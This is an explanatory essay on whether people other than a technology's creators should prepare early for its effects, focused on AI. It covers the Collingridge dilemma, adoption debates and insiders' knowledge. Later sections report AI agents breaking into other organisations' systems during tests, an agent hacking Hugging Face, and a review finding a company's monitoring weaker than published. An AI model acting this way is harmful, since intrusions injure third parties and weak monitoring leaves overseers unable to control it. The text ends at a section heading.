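# Whether people other than a technology's creators should anticipate and prepare for its effects in advance

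## What does it mean for outsiders to prepare in advance?

Most people affected by a new technology have no part in building it, but governments, schools, courts, employers and ordinary users still have to respond to it. They can study its likely effects and prepare for them in advance, or they can wait until the effects appear. Legislators and scholars have debated this choice since at least the 1960s, and the debate resumed over AI in July 2026. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which calls for preparing for AI's economic effects while their size and timing remain unknown. The economist John Cochrane replied, "You have to wait and see," on a podcast from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

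The statement runs to a few sentences and names no policies, so it is hard to tell how far the two sides disagree. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributed its broad support to wording that was "tight and vague". The economics writer Noah Smith held back from signing because of that vagueness, and asked in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026) what exactly the actions were. To "act" on AI could mean commissioning a study, designing a scheme for displaced workers or banning a product, and a good argument against one of these may not apply to another.

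### Creators and outsiders

Creators are the people and organisations that design and build a technology. Outsiders are everyone else who is affected by it or must respond to it, including users, workers, governments, scholars and the general public.

Many people are neither clearly creators nor clearly outsiders. Anton Korinek, one of the four economists who organised the 2026 statement, is a professor at the University of Virginia on leave at Anthropic, a company that builds AI models. The signatories also include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman. An investor may design nothing but still decide which designs get funded. Former employees know how a product works but can no longer change it. A government tester with access to an unreleased model knows things about it that its future users do not.

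Users also make the distinction between creators and outsiders less clear, because they cause some of a technology's effects by finding uses its makers never had in mind. Cochrane gives the example of trucks, which did more than replace horse wagons once people "found new things to do with them".

What a person knows about the technology and can change about it is a better guide to whether they are an outsider than who employs them. Creators usually have both knowledge and power, and most outsiders have little of either. The investor has power without much knowledge, and the former engineer has knowledge without much power.

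### Anticipation, preparation and restriction

Anticipation means working out what effects a technology may have, without yet acting on them. Economists do this when they write papers on how AI might affect employment.

Preparing means taking steps before a technology's effects arrive, so that the response is quicker or the harm is smaller. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, has ordered the state government to review early warning signals of labour market disruption, and his order mentions possible remedies such as subsidised employment. A state with these signals and remedies ready can act sooner if jobs start to disappear, and neither measure limits what an AI company may build.

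Restriction means any limit on developing or using the technology itself. For example, a rule might require a company to convince a regulator that an AI model is safe before releasing it, much as drug makers must convince the US Food and Drug Administration.

On the podcast, Cochrane opposed all of these. He argued against approval before release because a regulator with power over chatbots would use it to censor them, beginning with questions about the 2020 election or Tiananmen Square. He objected to Newsom's order because, he said, protecting jobs makes employers slow to hire, which does more harm than the problem it is meant to solve. He opposed more research because economists already produce a great many papers on AI, and he doubted that anyone can know what a wholly new technology will do.

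Even if the censorship argument is entirely right and no government should ever license a chatbot, that doesn't settle whether economists should study hiring or whether a state should have a retraining scheme ready. The same goes for most of Cochrane's historical examples. He cited the Chinese fleet of the 1400s, genetically modified food in Europe and nuclear power, and in each case, as he tells it, a government shut a technology down or held it back. Someone could accept all of these as examples of harmful restriction and still want the research and the retraining scheme.

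One objection is that even if the three are distinct in principle, one leads to another in politics, because researchers' warnings alarm voters and legislators who feel they must do something adopt whatever measure is available. Cochrane described a habit among experts of asking the public to "subsidize us to study it and regulate it ahead of time". The worry is fair, but it is a claim about how governments behave and needs its own evidence. It also has exceptions. When the podcast's host, Ryan Bourne, brought up the government's advance orders for mRNA vaccines, which committed money early to speed up a technology, Cochrane agreed that this was "a great one".

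Waiting means putting off study, preparation or restriction until people can observe the technology's effects or know its design. Outsiders can delay some of these without delaying the others. A government might study a technology from the start, prepare once it sees a plausible danger, and restrict it only when there is a good deal of evidence.

How long a government can safely wait depends on lead time, which is how long a response takes to build once somebody has decided on it. Korinek's comment on the 2026 statement, that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", is about lead time. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, lists the requirements for intervening against a risk: technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. A government can rarely get any of these quickly.

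### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of why timing is difficult comes from David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain and published *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, avoiding a technology's harmful effects requires knowing that it has or will have them and being able to change the technology to avoid them. Collingridge argued that people seldom have both at once, because a technology's effects are unknown while it is still easy to change, and by the time they are plain, change has become expensive and slow.

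Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution, the problems with lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Decades later everyone could see these effects, but they had become very hard to address.

Writers on the subject usually call the early difficulty the information problem. It arises partly because effects can come from combinations of technologies. A National Academies text on technology assessment describes how insecticide residues can stimulate the liver to make so much of certain enzymes that normal doses of some medicines stop working. A chemist studying only the insecticide or only the medicine would have had no reason to look for that effect.

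The later difficulty is the power problem. Technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many others. A city that has spread out along its roads cannot give up cars without also rearranging its housing, shops and workplaces.

People can take this as a reason either to control a technology early, while control is still easy, or to leave it alone, because early controllers do not know what they are doing. Collingridge accepted neither conclusion and had no faith in better forecasting. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that people deciding about a new technology act under ignorance, which is worse than risk because they cannot list every possible outcome, let alone give each one a probability.

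Collingridge proposed keeping technologies correctable, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when any damage they cannot soon undo at small expense is minor. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that, in practice, this meant a society should keep several technical options open and prefer many small units to a few huge ones. When it cannot tell what correcting a mistake would cost, it should choose the option with low fixed costs, so that it loses less if the choice turns out wrong. Collingridge's warning signs were large unit size, heavy capital costs, dependence on special infrastructure and a long wait between the decision to build and the finished product. He found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, large irrigation schemes and system-built tower blocks.

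Collingridge also described how a forecast can make itself come true, in a process he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow and build extra capacity just in case. Consumers adjust to the larger supply and use more, and the planners then take the growth as proof that they were right.

Keeping a technology correctable costs money, as Collingridge admitted. Small units give up economies of scale, and someone has to pay for the monitoring. Croy's main objection is that following the advice to stay flexible therefore requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, then nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring for it, or judged whether the mistakes to come would be bad enough to justify the expense.

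Croy is right that we cannot use the principle to decide how much flexibility to seek. But applying it takes only fairly rough foresight. Someone choosing between one giant power station and fifty small generators can tell, without knowing what will go wrong with either, which choice would be harder to reverse, and Collingridge argued that one can judge flexibility from the system itself. Croy's own solution also seems sensible. Few technologies are as unfamiliar as the car was in 1908. The electric car was also new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better. When knowledge is partial in this way, Croy would have developers pursue several designs and make sure some can be corrected.

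Collingridge's dilemma is about changing a technology, but people can often prepare for a technology without changing it. A government can train inspectors or draft emergency powers without persuading manufacturers to alter their designs, so it avoids much of the power problem, though it still has to guess what to train the inspectors for.

### How societies came to assess technologies from outside

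In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees of the US Congress took their expert advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money. Congress responded nine years later with *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, which declared it essential that the consequences of technology be "anticipated, understood, and considered" in making policy. The Act set up an Office of Technology Assessment to give Congress early indications of good and bad effects. A writer in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, remarked that such assessment could speed technology up as well as slow it down. The office's work was almost entirely anticipation, since it had no power over any technology and its reports set out the issues without recommending specific policies. It produced about 750 reports and other papers, according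 to the Congressional Research Service's history *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), before Congress stopped funding it in 1995 during a drive to shrink the government. Critics had said that it was slow, costly and sometimes biased, and that it duplicated other agencies' work.

The office illustrates how much lead time preparation needs. It had 42 staff in fiscal year 1974 and did not reach 151 until 1977, more than four years after the Act, and Congress had spent nine years deciding before that. The complaint about slowness shows that anticipation also takes time, and a careful study is of little use to a legislator who has already voted.

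European parliaments set up assessment offices of their own, and a different approach, constructive technology assessment, took shape in the Netherlands in the late 1980s. Schot (2001), a historian of technology, explains that the older kind of assessment aimed at public policy and took a technology's design as given, as if the public could only regulate the result. The constructive kind brings other people's concerns into the design while it can still change. *The past and future of constructive technology assessment* (Schot and Rip, 1997) describes the aim as softening the division of labour between those who promote a technology and those who control it. This partly avoids Collingridge's dilemma, because the people involved can learn and adjust throughout the work instead of choosing one moment to intervene. Genus and Stirling object that such exercises have dealt mostly with firms, researchers,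 funders and policy makers, and much less with ordinary citizens.

### The reasons for waiting

People who think that outsiders should wait give four main reasons, which do not all sit comfortably together:

- The creators understand the technology best, so other people should leave it to them to work out the effects.
- Nobody, creators included, can know what a really new technology will do, and studying it in advance yields only guesses.
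- Outsiders who start before the design has settled will get ready for the wrong thing and waste their work.
- Policy should rest on evidence, and there is none until the effects begin to show.

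## What is the case for preparing before the effects arrive?

Most people who want outsiders to start early do not claim to know what a technology will do. They argue from how long a response takes to build and how much a late one could cost. The argument has four premises:

1. Some effects of the technology may arrive faster than outsiders can build a response.
2. Some of those effects would be very costly or impossible to undo.
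3. Outsiders can do some useful preparation now.
4. This preparation costs little compared with what is at stake.

If all four are true, outsiders should start on the cheap and useful preparation without waiting for proof. The argument holds even if most effects of most technologies are slow and mild, because a few that are both fast and hard to reverse are enough to justify preparing. It does not directly justify restriction. Banning or licensing a product usually costs far more than training some inspectors, so anyone who wants a ban has to show separately that it is worth the cost.

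### What follows if a premise is false

If the first premise is false, outsiders will always get adequate warning, meaning a recognised sign at least one lead time before an effect arrives. A state that needs two years to set up a retraining scheme, and can see job losses coming three years ahead, loses nothing by waiting a year. Creators could also make the premise false by slowing down. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark writes in his newsletter that an elegant slowdown that gave people more time would probably be good, but that no coordinated global slowdown exists and rival companies and countries are racing (Clark 2026, *Import AI 458*). While that remains true, outsiders can get more time only by starting sooner.

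If a technology's effects are easy to undo, the only harm from responding late is what people suffer in the meantime, and trial and error works well enough. Collingridge's advice to keep technologies correctable amounts to trying to keep their effects easy to undo, which would weaken the case for preparing early. Pilots and surgeons have checklists because the risks they face are familiar. The philosopher Price (2024) points out in *Big bang, low bar* that with a new kind of risk, nobody has had the chance to learn what belongs on the list.

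The third premise fails if there is nothing useful to do yet. *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts much of this objection. An hour of work probably becomes more valuable as the critical moment approaches, and hardly anybody in the 1920s could have worked directly on Cold War nuclear policy. But some preparations take decades, such as training experts in security policy, earning credibility with officials or improving relations between states. In the article's example, a memo in 2050 announces that smarter-than-human AI is five years away, which would be too late to begin training the experts.

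An advantage of these investments is that they do not depend on the details of the technology. This generality also makes them hard to judge. A government can test whether a vaccine factory works, but it has no similar test for whether its officials have become wiser about risks in general.

The fourth premise is about the stakes. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He borrows an illustration from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, because missing a real one is so serious. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake.

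Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster rockets had warned the day before that cold weather could make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that a technology that might threaten everyone should meet a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts very roughly at one serious accident in 10 million flights.

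One objection is that anyone could then block anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a mugger gets money by promising an enormous reward that he will almost certainly not deliver. Price replies that the problem does not arise for AI, because experts give probabilities of catastrophe that are far from tiny. In one survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of outcomes such as human extinction from human-level AI at 5%. This figure summarizes opinions rather than measuring a rate, and Price accepts that such numbers are imprecise and contested.

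Douglas's comparison also limits the principle, because how much evidence people should demand depends on the harm that either possible mistake would do. If a government funds a study of a danger that turns out to be imaginary, it loses the price of the study. Banning a useful technology over an imaginary danger does much more harm, so a government needs better evidence to restrict a technology than to prepare for its effects.

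### Why the case applies to outsiders

The four premises leave open who should prepare. Creators know the product and can change it, which is a reason to leave the work to them, but they do not control most of the responses. An AI company can retrain its model, but it can't rewrite a school curriculum, reform liability law, decide what an insurer will cover or replace the old software in a hospital. The people who can do these things need their own time to prepare, however careful the creators are.

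This is true of good effects too. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but each drug must still go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. How soon patients benefit therefore depends partly on whether regulators find faster ways to test drugs, perhaps by computer simulation. Regulators can prepare by starting to look for these methods now.

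There is also a moral reason to prepare. Outsiders live with most of a technology's effects, so they have a claim to some say in decisions about it. The public has had little say in AI so far, according to a Stanford University study reported in The Next Web (Constantin, *Stanford AI100 report*, 2026). An assurance from the creators that their product is safe doesn't give them that say. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that even if a superintelligent system were safe and did as its makers intended, citizens could still lose control over their common life because nobody had planned for them to keep it.

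Outsiders have a claim to a say in a technology even if they can't predict its effects better than its creators can. That claim supports speaking early only where early choices limit later ones, which the Collingridge dilemma suggests is common. Otherwise, voters could wait until they can see the effects. Creators also have a financial interest in how those early choices go.

Price pointed out that in the *Challenger* case, institutions had the authority to hear the engineers, and everyone knew whose job it was to listen. No such institutions existed yet for AI when he was writing. He concluded that in the meantime the responsibility fell on whoever could influence the discussion, including scientific journals and national academies.

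### Lazar's four conditions

The four premises are too general to show which technologies deserve attention first. Lazar proposes four conditions under which anticipation is especially worthwhile:

- The technology is progressing rapidly.
- The gap between a research discovery and its use across society could be short.
- The possible outcomes vary widely, from very good to very bad.
- There are levers with which people can influence those outcomes in advance.

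Lazar thinks AI clearly meets the first. Earlier language models had two weaknesses that might have limited how capable they could become. They spent the same amount of computation on every word or part of a word, however hard the problem, and they could not easily undo a bad step. Newer "reasoning" models can think longer about hard problems and revisit earlier choices. It also seems clear to him that the possible outcomes vary widely, since AI might multiply the rate of economic growth or make networked computers impossible to defend.

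On the fourth, Lazar contrasts AI with human cloning. An ethicist who studies cloning can advise on whether to permit it but can do little to shape the process, whereas the designers of an AI system choose how it will behave. This is a good reason to anticipate effects, but creators control most of the measures he describes, and outsiders can influence those only indirectly, through law, purchasing or persuasion. Lazar does mention some measures that outsiders can take themselves, such as making society more resilient and drafting procedures that officials can adapt at short notice.

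Lazar's example of success is the response to discrimination by algorithms. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions about people would disadvantage minorities, proposed remedies and campaigned against the worst systems. The harm so far has been smaller than a reader of their work might have feared, and Lazar credits the warnings. He may be right, but the fears may instead have been exaggerated. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing places that heeded the warnings with places that did not, and Lazar offers no such comparison.

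### How quickly does AI spread?

Lazar himself calls the second condition contentious. If a discovery takes decades to change how people live, outsiders can watch its early effects and respond before the larger ones arrive. The main advocates of this view about AI are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who set it out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. They expected AI to transform society slowly, "on the timescale of decades".

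They reach this conclusion by dividing technological change into stages. First, someone invents a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as code editors with AI built in. A few people adopt the products early, and finally whole organisations rearrange their work around them. These stages move at different speeds. A company can release a better model overnight, but a hospital that wants to use it must still retrain staff, revise its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes.

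Lazar replies that software needs far less time to reach people than electricity did. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users. By 2010, a new technique for predicting which links people would click could go from a conference talk to 700 million Facebook users within months. Companies that develop or finance AI research already own much of the software that businesses use, so they can deliver a new model in an ordinary update. Start-ups have also built products that will become useful as soon as a good enough model exists. Lazar expects some fields to lag and others to receive very powerful systems almost at once.

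The adoption figures partly support both sides. Narayanan's 2025 slides for *AI as Normal Technology* reported that 40% of American adults used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More recently, Ming Lu, an adviser to the investment firm KKR, estimated that almost 90% of companies use AI and 6% see results, which Lu blames on the way companies are organised (Gordon, *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution*, Fortune, 2026). "Results" is a vague term and an investor is not a neutral judge, but both sets of figures show that AI has reached many people and firms quickly and has so far changed what they do much more slowly.

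Other observers in late 2026 say much the same. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the revolution could take a century. Lee Vinsel, who studies how people take up technologies, found adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (Vinsel, 2026) explains that most people wait until they can see that a tool is useful and easy to use, which they learn from others who tried it first.

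The second condition holds for some effects of AI but not others. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for effects that depend on organisations changing how they work, which include most effects on employment and productivity. It is much weaker where a few users can do the damage. A criminal can use a model that is good at finding software flaws without retraining a workforce or waiting for a regulator. Millions of lonely people can also start confiding in a company's chatbot without the company reorganising anything.

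Slow diffusion also gives outsiders less spare time than it appears to, because the habits, procedures and laws that slow the spread of AI also slow preparation for it. A school system that takes ten years to make good use of AI may take just as long to change its examinations so that pupils can't cheat with it, and the cheating can begin in the first year. Slow diffusion alone therefore doesn't show that outsiders can wait, since their response may be slower than the effects.

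In a November 2026 statement written with Rishi Bommasani, Narayanan and Kapoor still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities do. But they do not treat this as a reason to wait. They write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when somebody misuses one. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can automate AI research, partly as an early warning.

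They want that warning because such automation could overturn the argument. In a July 2026 talk to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He was not very worried about this, because he thinks no single laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Even so, the best-known proponents of slow diffusion and people who expect rapid change agree that some preparation should start now. They disagree about which effects will come first and how much time there is.

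### The aliens due in thirty years

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the case for preparing early with a story in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). As Henshall describes it in *Stuart Russell*, a profile for TIME magazine, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to say that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic reply saying that it is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Hawking, Russell and colleagues had used a similar story in a 2014 newspaper article. In a passage that Wei reproduces in *We should take Skynet seriously*, they ask what everyone, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", can do now.

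The story shows that a distant date doesn't justify doing nothing. Russell makes the same point with a hypothetical asteroid that astronomers expect to hit the Earth in 2069. Whether it is too soon to worry depends on both when the asteroid will arrive and how long it will take to build something that can deflect it.

But the people in the story know things that real outsiders usually do not. They have a clear message with a rough date, and nobody doubts that the arrival of aliens will matter. The economist Robin Hanson (2020) objects in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, his review of the book, that with AI, people have been told only that some sort of "thing" will "interact" with them at some future time. He compares this to hearing in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. In such cases he would gather general resources and wait, expecting to know a lot more a decade before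 the event.

This resembles the advice from 80,000 Hours in that both recommend building up general capacity, but they differ on how much notice is enough. Ten years is plenty of time to draft a law but perhaps too little to train a generation of experts. Hanson was also responding to a book in which Russell estimated that superintelligence was around eighty years away, and the case for waiting is weaker if it is much nearer. By 2023 Russell thought that general-purpose AI would probably arrive before anyone had worked out how to make it safe. That year he and more than 30,000 other people signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and he remarked that humanity had "returned to the office".

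The analogy also doesn't show how much preparation is justified. Russell quotes the writer Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both want a few bright people to start work on the problem and that neither group wants panic. Hanson replies that Russell asks for much more. Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives and to build ones that infer what people want from their behaviour. A reader might accept the alien analogy as a reason for a few bright people to start work, but still need a separate argument for changing what the whole field builds.

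Another difference is that aliens would come whatever humanity did, whereas people are building AI and can build it differently. People therefore have more room to act than the story suggests. They also have more to lose, because preparing for AI, unlike preparing for aliens, can mean giving up a useful product.

### Does talk of future effects feed hype?

Some critics object to anticipation on moral grounds. To discuss what powerful AI might do to society, a writer has to suppose that AI is or will soon be powerful, which is what the companies selling it want people to believe. Lazar notes that ethicists heard the same complaint in the 2000s when they wrote about nanotechnology. Nature's editors made the complaint about AI in a 2023 editorial. In an extract posted by the AI Now Institute, they argue that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, fuels competition between nations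 and weakens the case for regulation. They add that it lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

Lazar answers that a conditional statement cannot plausibly add to hype. Someone who writes that AI agents would concentrate power in large technology companies if they became reliable is not claiming that they will become reliable. He adds that shouting "hype" does not answer observable progress. Price objects that the editorial attacks the motives of the scientists who give the warnings. He thinks well-designed procedures try to filter out such attacks unless they bear on the credibility of the advice.

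Lazar's answer is logically right but a little too confident about readers, who easily forget the "if". Some of his own examples show critics forgetting it too. Writers who feared that targeted advertising would turn people into puppets had believed the advertisers' account of its power, and later research found its effects to be modest at best. Others predicted that AI-generated content would destroy democracy on its own. The objection gives outsiders good reason to check the sellers' claims before relying on them, but little reason to stop looking ahead, since that would leave only the sellers to describe the future.

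Vinsel suggests that hype does less lasting damage than its critics fear, at least among users. It prompts people to try a tool, but they trust their own experience and stop using it if it doesn't work for them. Governments and investors may find it harder to abandon a mistake.

### Does it draw attention from present harms?

Nature's editors also wanted people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday while AI poses risks today. On this view, attention is scarce, so legislators who spend time on extinction have less time for biased algorithms or deepfake pornography. Price sees no reason to choose, since good regulation has to deal with both kinds of risk. Lazar doubts that attention is fixed, and says that whether one cause helps or hinders another is an empirical question. But he accepts a related criticism, that writers who dwell only on the worst outcomes offer no guidance for the likelier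 worlds in which humanity survives and society changes permanently.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They recruited participants through a survey platform, balanced the samples for gender and ideology, and registered their hypotheses in advance.

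Participants in three groups read five news headlines with their opening lines, about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everybody then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be, though not every study included all three questions.

If catastrophe headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The results for immediate harms are below. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

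| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

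Only one of the seven changes was a decrease. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not reappear in the larger third study. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In every group of the third study, people rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones and about equal in impact.

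This is fairly good evidence that reading about catastrophe does not make people care less about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes further, stating that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments can't support that, because they measured opinions once, after a handful of headlines. The critics worry about years of coverage and about how editors, legislators and funders divide limited time and money. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

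Outsiders may have a better reason to talk about nearer effects. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to picture exponential growth. They find that people become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Schools, employers and health services can also prepare for effects in these areas without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

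## Do a technology's creators know its effects better than other people?

To prepare early, outsiders have to judge which effects are worth preparing for, and many engineers reasonably doubt that they can. People who build a system learn things about it that are never published, such as which parts fail first and which frightening faults somebody fixed years ago. They also work with new versions before anyone else sees them. An outsider can think up disasters without knowing any of this, because imagining a failure takes far less skill than preventing one.

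Yann LeCun made this argument about AI when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for helping develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he compared making AI safe to making jet engines reliable, and called people who say that AI is unsafe naive. Fortune (2023) reported his view that the public could trust experts to handle the problem: "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it." If he is right, outsiders' own preparations will mostly address faults that engineers would have removed anyway.

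### Do the people who build AI fear it?

As quoted by the forum writer jai, LeCun also called it a "simple fact" that people terrified of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as a person) "are rarely the people who actually build AI models", a claim anyone can check.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, have both warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak openly about them, and later that month Bengio published an essay on how AI systems might go rogue. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

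Builders were still giving such warnings in late 2026. In August, OpenAI said it would slow its development of new models, after an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face (X-Risk Daily, *X-Risk Weekly*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), his first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. In November, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia).

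These are prominent people, and "rarely" could still be true of the thousands of engineers who work in the field. But the share of engineers who are worried would be weak evidence of how dangerous the technology is, because people who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to take a job building it and more likely to leave, as Hinton did. Those who remain would tend to be calm even if the danger were real. Some people, though, build AI partly because they are worried. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as working at the front of the field to show that a company can build the technology responsibly.

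The disagreement among builders also undermines the advice to defer to them. LeCun told TIME that Hinton and Bengio cannot imagine how to make such systems safe, and that Hinton overestimates how smart language models are. He may be right, but to find out, outsiders would have to weigh one builder's reasons against another's, which deferring was supposed to spare them. Deferring also doesn't always mean waiting. Anyone who deferred to Amodei or Christiano in the autumn of 2026 would have started preparing at once.

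### How the technology works

Judging a technology's effects requires knowing at least three things: how it works, what it will soon be able to do, and what people will do with it. Creators' advantage is greatest in knowing how it works, because they have the designs, the test results and the records of what went wrong.

Staff at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, read the internal version of a report that Anthropic published in August 2026 on the risks from its own models. One section covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. The internal version also contained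 examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who had only the published report would have overrated the monitoring and could not have discovered the mistake.

A technology's creators can hold records of its effects without knowing what those records contain. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a batch that the search had missed, which contained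 a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of some 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

Only Anthropic could have searched those records, so LeCun's argument holds to that extent. But the company learned of the January break-in only after seven months, while answering an outsider's request.

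### What it will soon be able to do

Creators know about new abilities first. Brinsa writes that between August and October 2026, Anthropic showed METR test scores for unreleased models and let METR's evaluators question researchers about them. One of the most useful facts METR obtained was the date each model became available to most of the company's employees. A laboratory can use a model internally to help build the next one while everyone outside still judges progress by the last public release.

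Creators have a head start, probably of months rather than years, but it doesn't give them foresight. LeCun admitted to TIME that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well large language models worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", that is, as developers train larger models. X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI learned from testing that its Astra model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and only then paused parts of the model's development.

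*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a web page that argues against waiting, claims that AI engineers cannot predict a new system's specific capabilities before they run it. This seems fair for specific abilities but too strong if applied to overall progress. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The tasks were too few and too easy to show the most that the model could do, but the results were consistent with a model "roughly on-trend" with earlier ones. Someone who had extended the trend would have been about right on the model's general level, without knowing which tasks it would solve.

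Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the current model abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A good test of insiders' knowledge is whether they can tell how much AI is speeding up their own work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

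The two figures measure different things, so the staff may have been right about their own speed. Researchers who set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days can still wait weeks for computing time, and ten quick experiments can all fail. But if researchers can't easily infer their company's speed from their own, hands-on experience is an even poorer guide to how AI will affect an economy. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

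The answer matters because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. A warning is adequate only if somebody recognises it in time, and in this case people who had studied the company's internal evidence still could not be sure whether the warning had come.

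### Specialists and skilled generalists

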